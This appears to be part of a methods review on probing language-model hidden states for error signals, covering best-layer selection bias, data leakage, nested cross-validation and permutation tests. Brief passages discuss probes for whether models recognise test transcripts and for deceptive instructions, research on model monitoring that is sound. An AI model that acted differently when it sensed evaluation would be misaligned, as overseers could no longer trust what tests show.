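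The best layers for the ten Gemma models support this explanation. In three models, the best layer on SAD was within one layer of the best layer on the second collection. In four others, the two were at least 20 layers apart. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, the best layer was 16 on SAD and 47 on the other prompts. The score at SAD's best layer is therefore an unreliable predictor of the score on other prompts, even if it would hold up on more SAD questions. The formula for selection optimism covers only new data of the same kind, so it understates the drop to expect on a different dataset.

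The mean AUROC across layers can be near 0.5 even when the hidden states contain the information. A layer whose direction ranks the questions in reverse has an AUROC below 0.5 and cancels out a good layer in the mean. Twelve of the 36 means are below 0.5. For Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Nayan and colleagues also trained a logistic regression directly on SAD questions. It reached 0.996 on held-out questions, while the best transferred probe for the same model scored 0.707. Averaging over layers avoids picking a lucky one, but it doesn't measure how much information the best layer contains.

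The gap affects the paper's conclusion that models encode more than they express. Nayan and colleagues compare each model's best-layer probe AUROC with how well the model distinguishes test transcripts from ordinary ones when asked. The probe score is higher for nearly every model, but it is the highest of 15 to 47 attempts, while the behavioural score is a single attempt on another dataset. If a typical layer were used instead of the best one, the probes would average 0.53, below the stronger models' behavioural scores of 0.62 to 0.71.

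A best-layer score can also be used safely if its bias works against the conclusion. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studies probes for questions that leave out information needed to answer them, and finds that some transfer badly from one subject area to another. For each new area, it reports the score of the best layer, chosen on that area's own data, and treats it as an optimistic upper bound. Choosing the layer this way can raise a transfer score but not lower it, so it can't explain the poor results.

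The same paper tests whether searching over layers could have produced its signal by chance. Its weakest main result is an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, about seven standard errors above chance. Correcting for 49 layers lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.001, and the result passes easily. The test rules out pure luck but gives little information about how much the search inflated the score. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.686 for the best of 49 layers could be too high by up to 0.06 if the layers' errors are independent, or by about 0.02 if their correlation is 0.9.

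## Choosing or combining layers without inflating the score

The best layer's score is too high because researchers use the same answers to select the layer and to measure how well it works. They can avoid this by using other answers to choose the layer, choosing it without looking at any scores, or averaging over layers. None of these remedies works properly if closely related examples fall on both sides of a split.

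### Keeping related answers together

Related examples, such as several answers to one question or a true and a false version of one statement, share features that a probe could detect. They must stay in the same part of every split, including splits used only to choose the layer.

*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) trained probes to detect whether a passage contradicts the knowledge stored in the model. The dataset, NQ-Swap, contains each question twice, once with the original passage and once with a passage in which the answer has been changed. When Yen split the data by row, accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4 percent, far worse than guessing. Splitting by question raised it to 56 percent. The row split often put one version of a question in the training set and the other, nearly identical but with the opposite label, in the test set, so the probe had effectively learned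 the wrong answer to the test example.

Answers to the same question are more likely to share a label than answers to different questions, because a model tends to get easy questions right every time. The score therefore rises when answers to the same question leak across the training and held-out sets. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured the effect on about 36,000 maths problems, nearly all with four attempts by the same model. They split the data once by attempt and once by problem, holding out about 30 percent each time. In the split by attempt, 97.6 percent of the held-out attempts had another attempt at the same problem in the training set. Chance predicts about 97.3 percent, since the other three attempts are all held out 0.3³ = 2.7 percent of the time.

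The leak raised the AUROC by less than 0.01 for both models in the study, but it had a larger effect on a comparison between two kinds of wrong attempts. In the first kind, a single step ruined reasoning that could still have succeeded. In the second, the model could still have reached the right answer from every point that the researchers checked. The probe missed the first kind more often. After adjustment for length, difficulty and other variables, the difference in miss rates for the 4-billion-parameter model was 8.5 percentage points with the leak and 3.7 without it. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to count only differences above 8 points, so with the leak they would have reported a negligible effect as a finding.

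### A three-way split

The simplest remedy uses separate data for each purpose:

1. Divide the questions at random into a training, a validation and a test set, for example in the proportions 60, 20 and 20.
2. Train a probe at every layer on the training set.
3. Keep the probe with the highest AUROC on the validation set.
4. Score that probe once on the test set.

Choosing a layer by its validation score inflates that score, as with any best-layer score, but doesn't inflate its score on a separate test set. Splitting the data this way leaves fewer examples for each step. Testing on a fifth of Di Cicco's 444 programming tasks gives a standard error of about 0.035, compared with 0.016 for testing on all of them. A small validation set also makes choosing a worse layer more likely.

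The method fails if the researcher looks at the test score, changes the probe and tests again. The researcher is then using the test set to choose a probe, and the final score is the best of several.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation repeats the three-way split many times, so that every example serves for testing at some point. Di Cicco used it to choose among eight layers and five penalty strengths:

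1. Set aside a random 20 percent of the tasks, about 89, as the outer test set.
2. Divide the other 355 tasks into five parts. For each of the 40 combinations of layer and penalty, train on four parts and score on the fifth, until each part has served once for scoring.
3. Take the combination with the highest average AUROC and train it again on all 355 tasks.
4. Score this probe once on the outer test set.
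5. Repeat everything with 50 different outer splits and average the 50 test scores.

Every step that learns from data, including scaling the hidden states and principal component analysis, has to use only the training data. Di Cicco also refitted the correction for prompt length in every split. Each task contributed only one program, so no task could appear in both the training and test data.

Each outer split needs 200 inner fits and one final fit, which makes 10,050 fits in total. This takes little compute for logistic regression, because the language model has to compute the hidden states only once. Fitting attention probes or large neural networks that many times can require too much compute to be practical.

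The 50 test scores averaged 0.881. One might take this for the AUROC of layer 30, which won most often, but layer 30 won only 16 times:

| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen, of 50 | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

About two thirds of the test scores in the average therefore come from other layers. The 0.881 estimates how well the whole procedure, including the layer search, works on new tasks of the same kind when it has 355 tasks to learn from. To build a working detector, a researcher would run steps 2 and 3 once on all 444 tasks and use the layer that scored best. The 0.881 is a fair but slightly conservative estimate for that detector, because it has a quarter more training data. It would not be a fair estimate if the researcher picked the layer after looking at the test scores.

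A comparison is also fair only if both methods are tuned and evaluated the same way. Di Cicco tested a baseline that uses only prompt length on the same outer splits as the probe and chose its penalty on the inner splits. Three nonlinear models of prompt length, tuned the same way, did no better than the baseline's 0.657. The gap between the probe and prompt length therefore doesn't come from tuning one more than the other.

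The 95 percent interval of ±0.008 reflects only the random choice of splits. If we treat the result as one test on 266 failed and 178 successful programs, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval of about ±0.03, nearly four times as wide.

Nested cross-validation also cannot find a layer left out of the search. Di Cicco searched only the top eight of 36 layers, partly because Alain and Bengio had found that classes become easier to separate with depth in image networks. Layers 29 and 30, at the lower edge of the range, scored best in 29 of the 50 splits, so a better layer may lie below them. If so, the model's states might support a score above 0.881, but 0.881 itself would not be inflated.

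### Why the best layer is hard to name

The best-scoring layer kept changing because the layers performed almost equally well. In a separate comparison, Di Cicco found that all eight layers had average cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878.

Suppose two layers' true scores differ by 0.005 and the errors in their measured scores have a correlation of 0.9. With 444 tasks, the difference between the measured scores has a standard error of 0.016 × √(2 × 0.1) = 0.007, so the worse layer would score higher about one time in four. Reducing this to one time in twenty would take about 2,400 tasks. Picking the worse layer hardly matters for a detector, since it lowers the score by only 0.005, but it matters a great deal for a claim about where in the model correctness is represented.

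More data does not always show which layer is best. Subhnil and colleagues had 144,000 attempts for each of two Qwen3 models and trained a small transformer probe at each layer to predict whether the final answer would be right. They scored the probes on steps from the middle of the reasoning. The AUROC formed a broad plateau in the upper-middle layers and peaked at layer 23 in both models, at 0.726 for the smaller one and 0.712 for the larger. The 95 percent interval at the smaller model's peak runs from 0.708 to 0.745 and overlaps those of most neighbouring layers. This overlap does not prove that the layers are equally good, because all layers were scored on the same attempts and share much of their error. An interval for the difference between two layers would be narrower and would test directly whether they differ.

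The peak layer also depended on the measure. AUROC peaked at the same depth in both models, but usable information, which is how much the states reduce a probe's loss, peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one.

The best layer can also depend on the dataset. Lee and colleagues tested three sets of prepared answers and found that the best layers for Llama-3.1-8B were 14, 12 and 13, while layer 18 was best for Qwen2.5-7B on all three. A plot of the scores at every layer, along with how often each layer scored highest, is more informative than the number of the best layer alone.

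### A layer fixed in advance

Fixing the layer before seeing any scores avoids selection optimism at the risk of a poor layer, and it leaves all the data for training and testing. The AUROCs below are averages over the three models that Lee and colleagues tested on prepared answers:

| Rule | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layer | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
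| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Average over all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Oracle layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

A random layer came within 0.02 of the oracle on HaluEval-Dialogue but fell 0.06 short on TruthfulQA. The middle layer was the best fixed choice on all three datasets. It is a sensible default for similar models, though it may do worse on generated answers, which this comparison did not cover.

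Researchers must choose the layer before seeing the results. A researcher who tries several layers and then reports the middle one because it did well has still selected it by its score, even if the middle layer looks like a natural choice.

Another option is to choose the layer using a different label. Subhnil and colleagues picked layers 23 and 24 by how well they predicted the final answer, then used them to study different kinds of failure. Because the search did not use labels for those kinds of failure, it could not directly favour any result about them. However, a layer chosen for one label may not work well for another.

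### A rule that needs no labels

Labels can inflate a layer's score only if researchers use them to choose the layer. Wang and colleagues choose it without labels, using a rule called FEPoID ("first effective peak of intrinsic dimension") that depends only on how the hidden states are arranged.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of points locally. The points on a crumpled sheet of paper have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is two. To estimate it, Wang and colleagues find the distances r₁ and r₂ from each state to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The volume of a ball of radius r grows as rᵈ in d dimensions. If the states are spread evenly over short distances, (r₁/r₂)ᵈ is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and

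P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x⁻ᵈ.

The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. The estimate is the value of d that best fits the observed ratios. The rule then works as follows:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of the states at every layer.
2. List the peaks, where the dimension is higher than at both neighbouring layers, starting from the lowest layer.
3. Discard a peak if the dimension rises steadily from the layer after it to the layer w steps above it, and ends up higher than the peak.
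4. Choose the first peak that remains, or the lowest peak if none does.

For example, suppose that nine layers have dimensions of 8, 12, 11, 13, 15, 14, 10, 9 and 16, and that w is 3. The rule excludes the peak of 12 at layer 2 because the next three values rise from 11 to 15. The peak of 15 remains, so the rule picks layer 5. Taking the highest dimension would give layer 9.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the early peak reflects abstract meaning, while the late one reflects surface details that the model needs for predicting the next word. They compared the rule with six others, using a small neural network as the probe at the last generated token. The table shows two of the six, the lowest validation loss and the highest intrinsic dimension. The AUROCs are averages over five question-answering datasets or two summarisation datasets:

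| Task and model | FEPoID | Lowest validation loss | Highest intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.684 |
| Questions, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.853 | 0.846 | 0.807 |
| Questions, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.706 | 0.711 | 0.648 |
| Summaries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.608 | 0.591 | 0.600 |
| Summaries, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.771 | 0.712 | 0.734 |

On questions, FEPoID does about as well as choosing the layer with the lowest validation loss. It does clearly better on summaries, but validation loss may be a weak baseline there, because the layer with the lowest loss may not have the highest AUROC. Choosing the layer by validation AUROC would have been a stricter comparison.

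Wang and colleagues also plot how far the AUROC at each method's chosen layer falls below the AUROC at the oracle layer. The gap is small for FEPoID, but the plot compares it with two other detection methods that choose layers in their own ways, so it does not show that FEPoID beats other layer-selection rules for the same probe. In a more direct check, they used logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B at FEPoID's chosen layer and the three layers on each side. The chosen layer had the highest score on three of the five question sets and was within 0.003 of the highest on the other two.

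In that check, the PsiLoQA score dropped surprisingly from 0.885 at FEPoID's layer to 0.792 one layer higher, then rose to 0.856 at the layer after that. The test set has about 8,000 answers, so sampling noise cannot explain the drop, and the training of that probe may have gone wrong. Researchers could detect a badly trained probe with a validation set, but not with a label-free rule.

The rule also requires the researcher to set w, which was 7 for most models and 3 for the smallest. Results changed little with w in most cases, but choosing it by test AUROC would reintroduce selection on the test data. Wang and colleagues also developed the rule after looking at dimension curves for the same question sets they used to evaluate it, so its success on summaries is stronger evidence than its success on questions.

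FEPoID saves little computation for a correctness probe. It took 10 seconds for all 32 layers, compared with 30 seconds for training a probe at each one. The final probe needs labelled answers anyway, so the main benefit is not having to set any aside to choose the layer.

### Averaging over layers

When neighbouring layers are almost equally good, a researcher can combine them instead of picking a winner. Lee and colleagues call their version LayerMix:

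1. Score a linear probe at every layer by cross-validation within the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores.
3. Train a separate probe at each of the five on all the training data.
4. Average their five predicted probabilities for each new answer.

LayerMix averaged 0.954 on prepared answers, compared with 0.952 for the oracle layer and 0.941 for the middle layer. Across 25 models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, it matched or beat the oracle layer in 72 of 75 combinations of model and dataset. Scoring the layers and training the final probes took about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples. In use, the detector reads five hidden states instead of one, but the model already computes them all.

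The gain over the oracle is small because the five probes make nearly the same mistakes. In the Gaussian model used earlier for combining tokens, averaging five equally good scores with pairwise correlation r multiplies their separation by √(5/(1 + 4r)). A rise from 0.952 to 0.954 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97. If the correlation were only 0.5, the average would reach 0.984.

The result shows that researchers don't need the oracle layer, but it doesn't clearly show that averaging layers works better than choosing one. Lee and colleagues' one-layer comparison uses the oracle, and they don't report the score of one layer chosen by the same inner cross-validation. They also had to choose how many layers to average. Averaging three or ten layers gave 0.952 and seven gave 0.953, so five was the best setting tried, by about as much as LayerMix's lead over the oracle. However, the oracle's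 score is slightly inflated, which makes it harder to match.

Averaging over all layers requires no selection. It reached 0.944, and on FaithDial it did slightly better than LayerMix. On TruthfulQA it fell to 0.916, worse than the middle layer alone, because averaging gives weak layers the same weight as strong ones.

More flexible ways of combining layers did worse. Joining the states of three layers into one vector scored 0.870, even though the middle layer, one of the three, scored 0.941 by itself. A probe that learns how much to weight each layer reached 0.928, but it trained on two thirds of the data in each split, while LayerMix trained on four fifths. Averaging the probes' output probabilities adds no weights to fit, which probably explains why it did better with limited data.

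Averaging layers does not by itself remove the upward bias from choosing them by their test scores. If a researcher picks the five layers with the highest test scores and reports their average on the same test set, the result is still inflated.

### A permutation null that repeats the search

The best-layer score is a natural test statistic when the question is only whether the states contain any signal. A permutation null provides the right baseline by repeating the same layer search on shuffled labels. A baseline of 0.5 is too low, because the best of many useless layers also scores above 0.5 by chance.

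Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, did this for Qwen2.5-1.5B with 45 pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At each layer, the method takes the difference between the two hidden states of every pair and finds the main direction of these differences. It then uses this direction to score held-out pairs. The test has four steps:

1. Find the highest held-out AUROC of any layer, A_obs.
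2. Swap the labels "true" and "false" at random within each pair.
3. Repeat the entire analysis, including the search over layers, and record the highest AUROC, A_b.
4. Do this B times and compute

p = (1 + number of runs with A_b ≥ A_obs) / (B + 1).

The 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so p cannot be zero. The observed maximum was 0.938. The maxima from 200 shuffles averaged 0.588, and 95 percent of them were below 0.664. None reached 0.938, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

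The average of 0.588 directly measures the score that a search over 29 layers produces from noise. The formula for the best of many Gaussian errors gives about 0.62 if errors at different layers are independent and 0.54 if their correlation is 0.9, and the measured value lies between these.

Shuffling must preserve the structure of the data. Vicidomini swaps labels within pairs so that each pair still has one true and one false statement. When a model has answered each question several times, the labels for one question tend to agree. Shuffling them individually would destroy this agreement and make the null distribution too narrow, so it is safer to move all of a question's labels together.

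The p-value does not measure how strong the signal is. Vicidomini found AUROCs of 0.938 on the 45 pairs, 0.792 on 250 pairs from a collection of facts called CounterFact, and 0.638 on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA. All three had a p-value of 0.005, the smallest possible with 200 shuffles.

The shuffled-label null also cannot correct the size of the score. Subtracting the 0.088 by which shuffled labels exceeded chance would lower 0.938 to 0.850, which removes too much for two reasons. First, AUROC is much less noisy near 1 than near 0.5. For 45 true and 45 false statements, the standard error is 0.061 at an AUROC of 0.5 and 0.027 at 0.938. Second, when some layers are clearly better than others, fewer of them are likely to score highest by chance. A nested estimate is needed instead.

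A small p-value also doesn't show that the signal reflects correctness. In Di Cicco's study, prompt length alone would easily pass a permutation test, since its AUROC was more than five standard errors above chance.

Each shuffle takes as much compute as the original search. Repeating Di Cicco's full nested procedure 200 times would take about two million fits, although fewer outer splits would be enough for a test.

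### Random directions

When a probe is trained on one dataset and applied to another, its direction may be no better than an arbitrary one. Yen asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to break biographies with an altered year into separate claims, and allowed it to correct mistakes. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. Yen then tested whether the probes trained on NQ-Swap could tell the two kinds of claim apart.

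Their AUROC ranged from 0.28 to 0.98 across layers 8 to 28 and was highest at layer 28. The transfer was a clear success by the standard of a permutation test that repeated the search over layers. The test gave p = 0.0005, the smallest value possible with 2,000 shuffles.

Yen also scored the claims along 1,000 random directions at each layer. At layer 28, the middle 95 percent of AUROCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.91. Random directions can score this far from 0.5 when the states vary mostly along a few directions. If one direction has far more variance than all the others combined, and separates the two kinds of claim with an AUROC of 0.9, almost any random probe mainly reflects that direction. About half of the probes then score near 0.9 and the other half near 0.1, depending on their sign. Yen considers this kind of explanation plausible but did not test it. Probes trained directly on the claims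 reached 0.98 or more at every layer, so the two kinds were easy to separate.

The permutation test shuffles the labels to check whether the probe's scores are related to them at all. The comparison with random directions checks whether training on NQ-Swap produced a better direction than chance would have. Only the comparison with random directions is relevant to a claim that both datasets involve the same mechanism, and even if the trained direction does better, that would not prove the claim.

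Searching over layers makes it more likely that a random direction will appear significant. A random direction exceeds the 97.5th percentile at a given layer 2.5 percent of the time. If the 21 layers were independent, it would do so at one or more of them 41 percent of the time. Yen therefore used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of the 21 p-values by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. Only layer 28 remained significant, with a corrected p of about 0.02. When Yen drew the random directions to match the variation in the claims' hidden states, the corrected p rose to 0.15 and no layer was significant.

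The number of random draws limits how small a p-value such a test can produce. Yen also used 100 probes trained on shuffled labels as a null, for which the smallest possible p is 1/101. The correction multiplies this by 21, giving 0.21, so no result could have been significant. Reaching 0.05 after the correction takes at least 419 draws. A permutation null built from the maximum score over layers doesn't need the correction, because it already accounts for the search over layers.

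Choosing the layer on NQ-Swap alone would have kept the biographies out of the search, but it would have favored layer 20 over layer 28. Accuracy on held-out NQ-Swap questions was 88 percent at layer 20 and 82 percent at layer 28. On the biographies, the layer 20 probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63, well within the range of scores from random directions.

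## What the biases do to claims that a model knows its errors

A single-token linear probe can score too low because it misses part of the signal, and the score of its best layer can be too high because of selection optimism. Define the missed signal as the gap between the AUROC of the best possible readout and the AUROC that the chosen probe would get on new answers. Then, on average,

reported score = best possible score − missed signal + selection optimism.

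The two biases cancel only by accident. Suppose the best possible readout would have an AUROC of 0.80, while the linear probe at each of 32 layers has a true AUROC of 0.75. If the errors in the layers' measured AUROCs are independent, reporting the best layer raises the average score to 0.80 when the test set has about 200 wrong and 200 right answers. If those errors have a correlation of 0.9, the same happens with about 20 of each. With 1,000 of each, the reported score averages 0.76 to 0.77, depending on the correlation. With unlimited test data it falls to 0.75, because more data removes the best-layer bias but doesn't recover the signal the probes miss.

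Which bias matters more depends on the claim:

| Claim | Main danger |
|---|---|
| The model encodes its errors | Selection optimism |
| The model does not encode its errors | Missed signal |
| The model's states reveal more than its stated confidence | Selection optimism, along with a weak measure of confidence |
| One model or method encodes more than another | Either bias, if it is larger on one side |

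### Claims that a model encodes its errors

If a single-token probe misses signal, the claim that a model knows its errors can only look weaker than it should. Selecting the best layer biases results upward, which can make the claim look true when it is false, especially with little data.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) shows how high a score can come from noise. The study probes four language models for signs of how familiar they are with an entity, and checks the best layer's score by repeating the whole layer search on shuffled labels. With shuffled labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged around 0.65, and the 95th percentile was between 0.721 and 0.742, depending on the model. A best-layer AUROC of 0.70 would therefore be no evidence of a signal in these data. If a model had 32 layers with independent errors, the best of 32 useless probes would average 0.65 only if the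 test set had about 30 examples of each class.

This objection does not apply to a high score on a large test set, but such a score may still not show that the probe detects errors. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write conclusions to logical arguments and first labelled the conclusions by matching keywords. When two language models judged the same conclusions instead, the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 percent. Keyword labels partly reflect wording, so a probe can predict them by detecting wording, even if the researcher chose the layer carefully.

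### Claims that a model does not encode its errors

Picking the layer with the best score tends to overstate how well a probe works, so a poor score from even the best layer strengthens a negative claim. This bias therefore can't explain the weak transfer between subject areas that *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports for probes that detect unanswerable questions.

But the highest score sets an upper limit only on how well these probes transfer. They are linear, read only the last prompt token, and use a direction learned from other data. The states may contain a signal that such probes miss, and the paper gives two examples.

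The first comes from conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit. Probes trained on single questions had to detect whether the user had said enough for the model to answer. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, their AUROCs were between 0.20 and 0.55. Probes trained on the conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935, so the activations contained information that the single-question probes missed. A classifier that saw only the user's words did nearly as well as the probes trained on the conversations.

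An AUROC of 0.20 is as informative as one of 0.80, because reversing the probe's scores would turn one into the other. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about a probe for deceptive instructions, where a score below chance can mean that the signal has changed sign. A search for the highest AUROC ranks such a layer last. Researchers could instead search for the larger of A and 1 − A, where A is the AUROC, but this uses the test labels to choose the sign. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, a useless probe at a single layer would then average 0.53 instead of 0.50.

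In the second example, probes trained on questions that nobody can answer, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics, were tested on detecting maths problems with missing information. The AUROC for Gemma-4-12B was 0.51. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden states that word frequencies could predict and retrained the probe, the AUROC rose to 0.80. The original probe had apparently relied on wording, which hid a direction that works on both kinds of question. The paper therefore leaves open whether models represent the two kinds separately.

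The argument about optimistic selection also doesn't cover the paper's main comparison between datasets, which used the layer with the best average score within each dataset. A layer can work well within a dataset but transfer badly to others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. At layers 4 to 10, these probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, whereas probes from the middle layers generalised well. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, four of six models met the criterion for failed transfer at the shared layer, and all six met it when the researchers chose the layer using only the training dataset. Choosing the layer this way avoids optimistic selection, but it may miss a layer where the signal transfers.

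### Claims that the states reveal more than the stated confidence

Choosing the best of 32 layers gives a probe an advantage over a confidence score that involves no such choice. In the earlier example with 100 answers of each kind, the advantage was 0.02 to 0.07 in AUROC. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of models that generate text by diffusion, compares the highest AUROC of any layer with that of measures such as token entropy, and states that the layer was chosen using the same scores.

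The probe also learns from labelled answers, which usually aren't used to adjust the model's stated confidence. A probe can therefore predict errors better than stated confidence does because of the layer search, its training or a poor choice of confidence measure, as well as because it uses information that the model doesn't express.

### An error planted in the text

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, report one of the widest gaps between probes and confidence. They generated two- to four-step arithmetic problems. For each problem, the model read either a correct partial solution or a corrupted one with a wrong result in the first step. The wrong result might be too high by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. The probe had to tell the two versions apart.

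Goel and colleagues trained two linear probes at every layer, one on the last token's state and one on the mean state over all tokens. They chose the layer and input with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation. For comparison, they computed six measures of uncertainty from the model's next-token probabilities. The last column of the table gives the probe's AUROC for predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong.

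| Model | Probe, last token | Probe, mean | Best of six confidence measures | Probe, predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

Asking the models for a confidence score didn't help either. Their scores were almost all very high or very low, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both extremes.

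Selection optimism cannot explain the gap. The accuracies that Goel and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B (29.1, 27.9, 12.8 and 1.2 percent) all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 86, so they probably tested 86 problems in each condition. With 86 correct and 86 corrupted solutions, an AUROC of 0.99 has a standard error of about 0.008. Counting the input embeddings as a layer, a 36-layer model has 37 layers to choose from in each of two modes, or 74 candidates. Picking the highest score would overstate the AUROC by at most 0.02 if the candidates' estimation errors were independent, and by about 0.006 if they had a correlation of 0.9. The smallest gap in the table is 0.295. Even if no layer carried any signal, the best candidate's AUROC would average only about 0.61.

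Selection may have helped the confidence measures more than the probes. AUROC estimates are noisier near 0.6 than near 1, so taking the best of six confidence measures could have raised their reported AUROC by as much as 0.05.

It is far less certain that the probes detected something the model knows. The correct and corrupted solutions contain different numbers, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units and length could reveal the corruption. They trained probes on four types of error and tested them on the fifth, and the AUROC never fell below 0.91. They also kept all versions of a problem in the same fold, which changed the scores by at most 0.003. But all 500 problems came from only 12 templates, so a probe could still learn which results are normal for a template.

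One result from Goel and colleagues suggests that a probe can detect errors largely from the text alone. For Qwen2.5-3B, the mean-pooled probe already reached about 0.91 at layer 0. This layer holds the input embeddings, which represent each token without its context, so the probe could use only which tokens were present. No token has received information from any other at layer 0, which conflicts with their suggestion that the later tokens had already absorbed the error.

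The probe on the last token scored exactly 0.5 at layer 0 and gained about 0.4 in the first layer. The researchers take this as evidence that the signal comes from computation. However, the score at layer 0 would also be 0.5 if every prompt ended with the same token, and a single layer of attention can bring in the numbers from earlier in the text. Such a sudden rise seems more likely to come from copying those numbers than from checking the arithmetic.

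Confidence measures such as entropy describe how uncertain the model is about its next token, which is different from whether the text contains an error. A model that uses a wrong number planted in the text may continue with no uncertainty at all. A low score on detecting planted errors therefore doesn't show that these measures are poor at detecting the model's own mistakes.

Missed signal is the main threat to the paper's finding that the probes cannot predict failure. To predict failure, Goel and colleagues reused the probe that detects planted errors instead of training a new one, and they tested it only on corrupted solutions. A perfect detector would give every corrupted solution a high score, so its scores would barely distinguish harmful errors from harmless ones. A probe trained on failures might do better.

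The definition of failure also makes the result harder to interpret. A case counts as a failure if the model answers correctly after the correct partial solution but wrongly after the corrupted one. Outside thinking mode, the models solved only 23 to 31 percent of problems even with the correct partial solution, so most non-failures also ended in a wrong answer. The AUROC therefore does not measure how well wrong final answers can be predicted. At most about 27 of 86 problems could count as failures, so the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.07 or more, and the test could easily miss a modest signal.

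Goel and colleagues claim only that a probe can decode the corruption, not that the corruption signal causes wrong answers. When they had the model redo the corrupted step, the share of cases the probe flagged fell from 96–100 percent to 32–39 percent, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly.

### A right answer that the model did not give

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, chose the probe's layer on separate data and used mistakes that the models made themselves. Each prompt lists eight entities, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity. The pairs change in every trial, so the model can't answer from memory of its training data. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicts the right action word.

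The training, validation and test sets each contained 200 trials. Across 14 models with enough mistakes to analyse, the probe identified the right word in 32 percent of the trials that the model got wrong. That is 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5 percent expected from picking one of the eight listed words at random, with a 95 percent interval from 10.1 to 29.6 points.

This margin is more trustworthy because the layer was chosen on separate data. The test sets contained between 63 and 178 wrong trials. With 100 wrong trials, choosing the best of 32 layers on the test data could have added 0.10 to the probe's accuracy if the layers' errors were independent, or 0.03 if their correlation was 0.9. The best layer also changed between repeated runs for 10 of the 16 models, so the choice was sensitive to noise.

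Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about all eight entities in turn, to check that the probes were not just picking out a recent or prominent word. The probe's predictions changed with the question, and their accuracy was 0.371 above the random baseline.

The 0.196 margin still makes the probe look better than the model for a trivial reason. The model's accuracy is zero by definition on trials it got wrong, so any readout that makes different mistakes will beat it. Comparing accuracy across all trials is fairer. For 9 of the 16 models, the probe was more accurate in the test with all eight questions than the model was on the main task. The probe's accuracy was 0.714 against the model's 0.259 for Pythia-1.4B, but 0.515 against 0.571 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some models' states clearly contain more information than their answers show, but there is no sign of this for others.

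A state can also contain the right answer without containing any sign that the model's answer is wrong. The probe's confidence detected errors no better than the model's own confidence did, with a difference in AUROC of 0.003 (interval −0.017 to 0.024). Ravulapalli and colleagues got a better detector by also checking whether the probe and the model gave the same answer. Its AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's confidence, but only 0.025 higher than that of the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a difference whose interval includes zero.

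They also have evidence that the decoded answer can affect the model's output. When the probe and the model disagreed, shifting the hidden state towards the probe's answer raised accuracy on all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average. Random shifts of the same size corrected few mistakes. The task is artificial and has one-word answers, so the result may not extend to ordinary text.

### Better measures of what the model expresses

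Villuri and colleagues show that the choice of confidence measure can matter a lot. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, so the model's internal states seem to contain far more information about validity than its answers do.

Most of that information was already in the model's output probabilities. The difference between the scores (logits) for "yes" and "no" was larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887, but it was always positive, so the model always answered "yes". Raising the cut-off for a "yes" increased accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without using hidden states. The probe's remaining lead was 0.076, and only 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

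Villuri and colleagues chose the layer within the training part of each split, which changed the probe's score by no more than 0.001. The choice of baseline therefore mattered far more than the choice of layer for the smallest model. A careless layer search could have mattered for the largest model, because with 600 conclusions of each kind it could inflate the score by up to 0.006 if errors were independent, which is most of the 0.008 lead.

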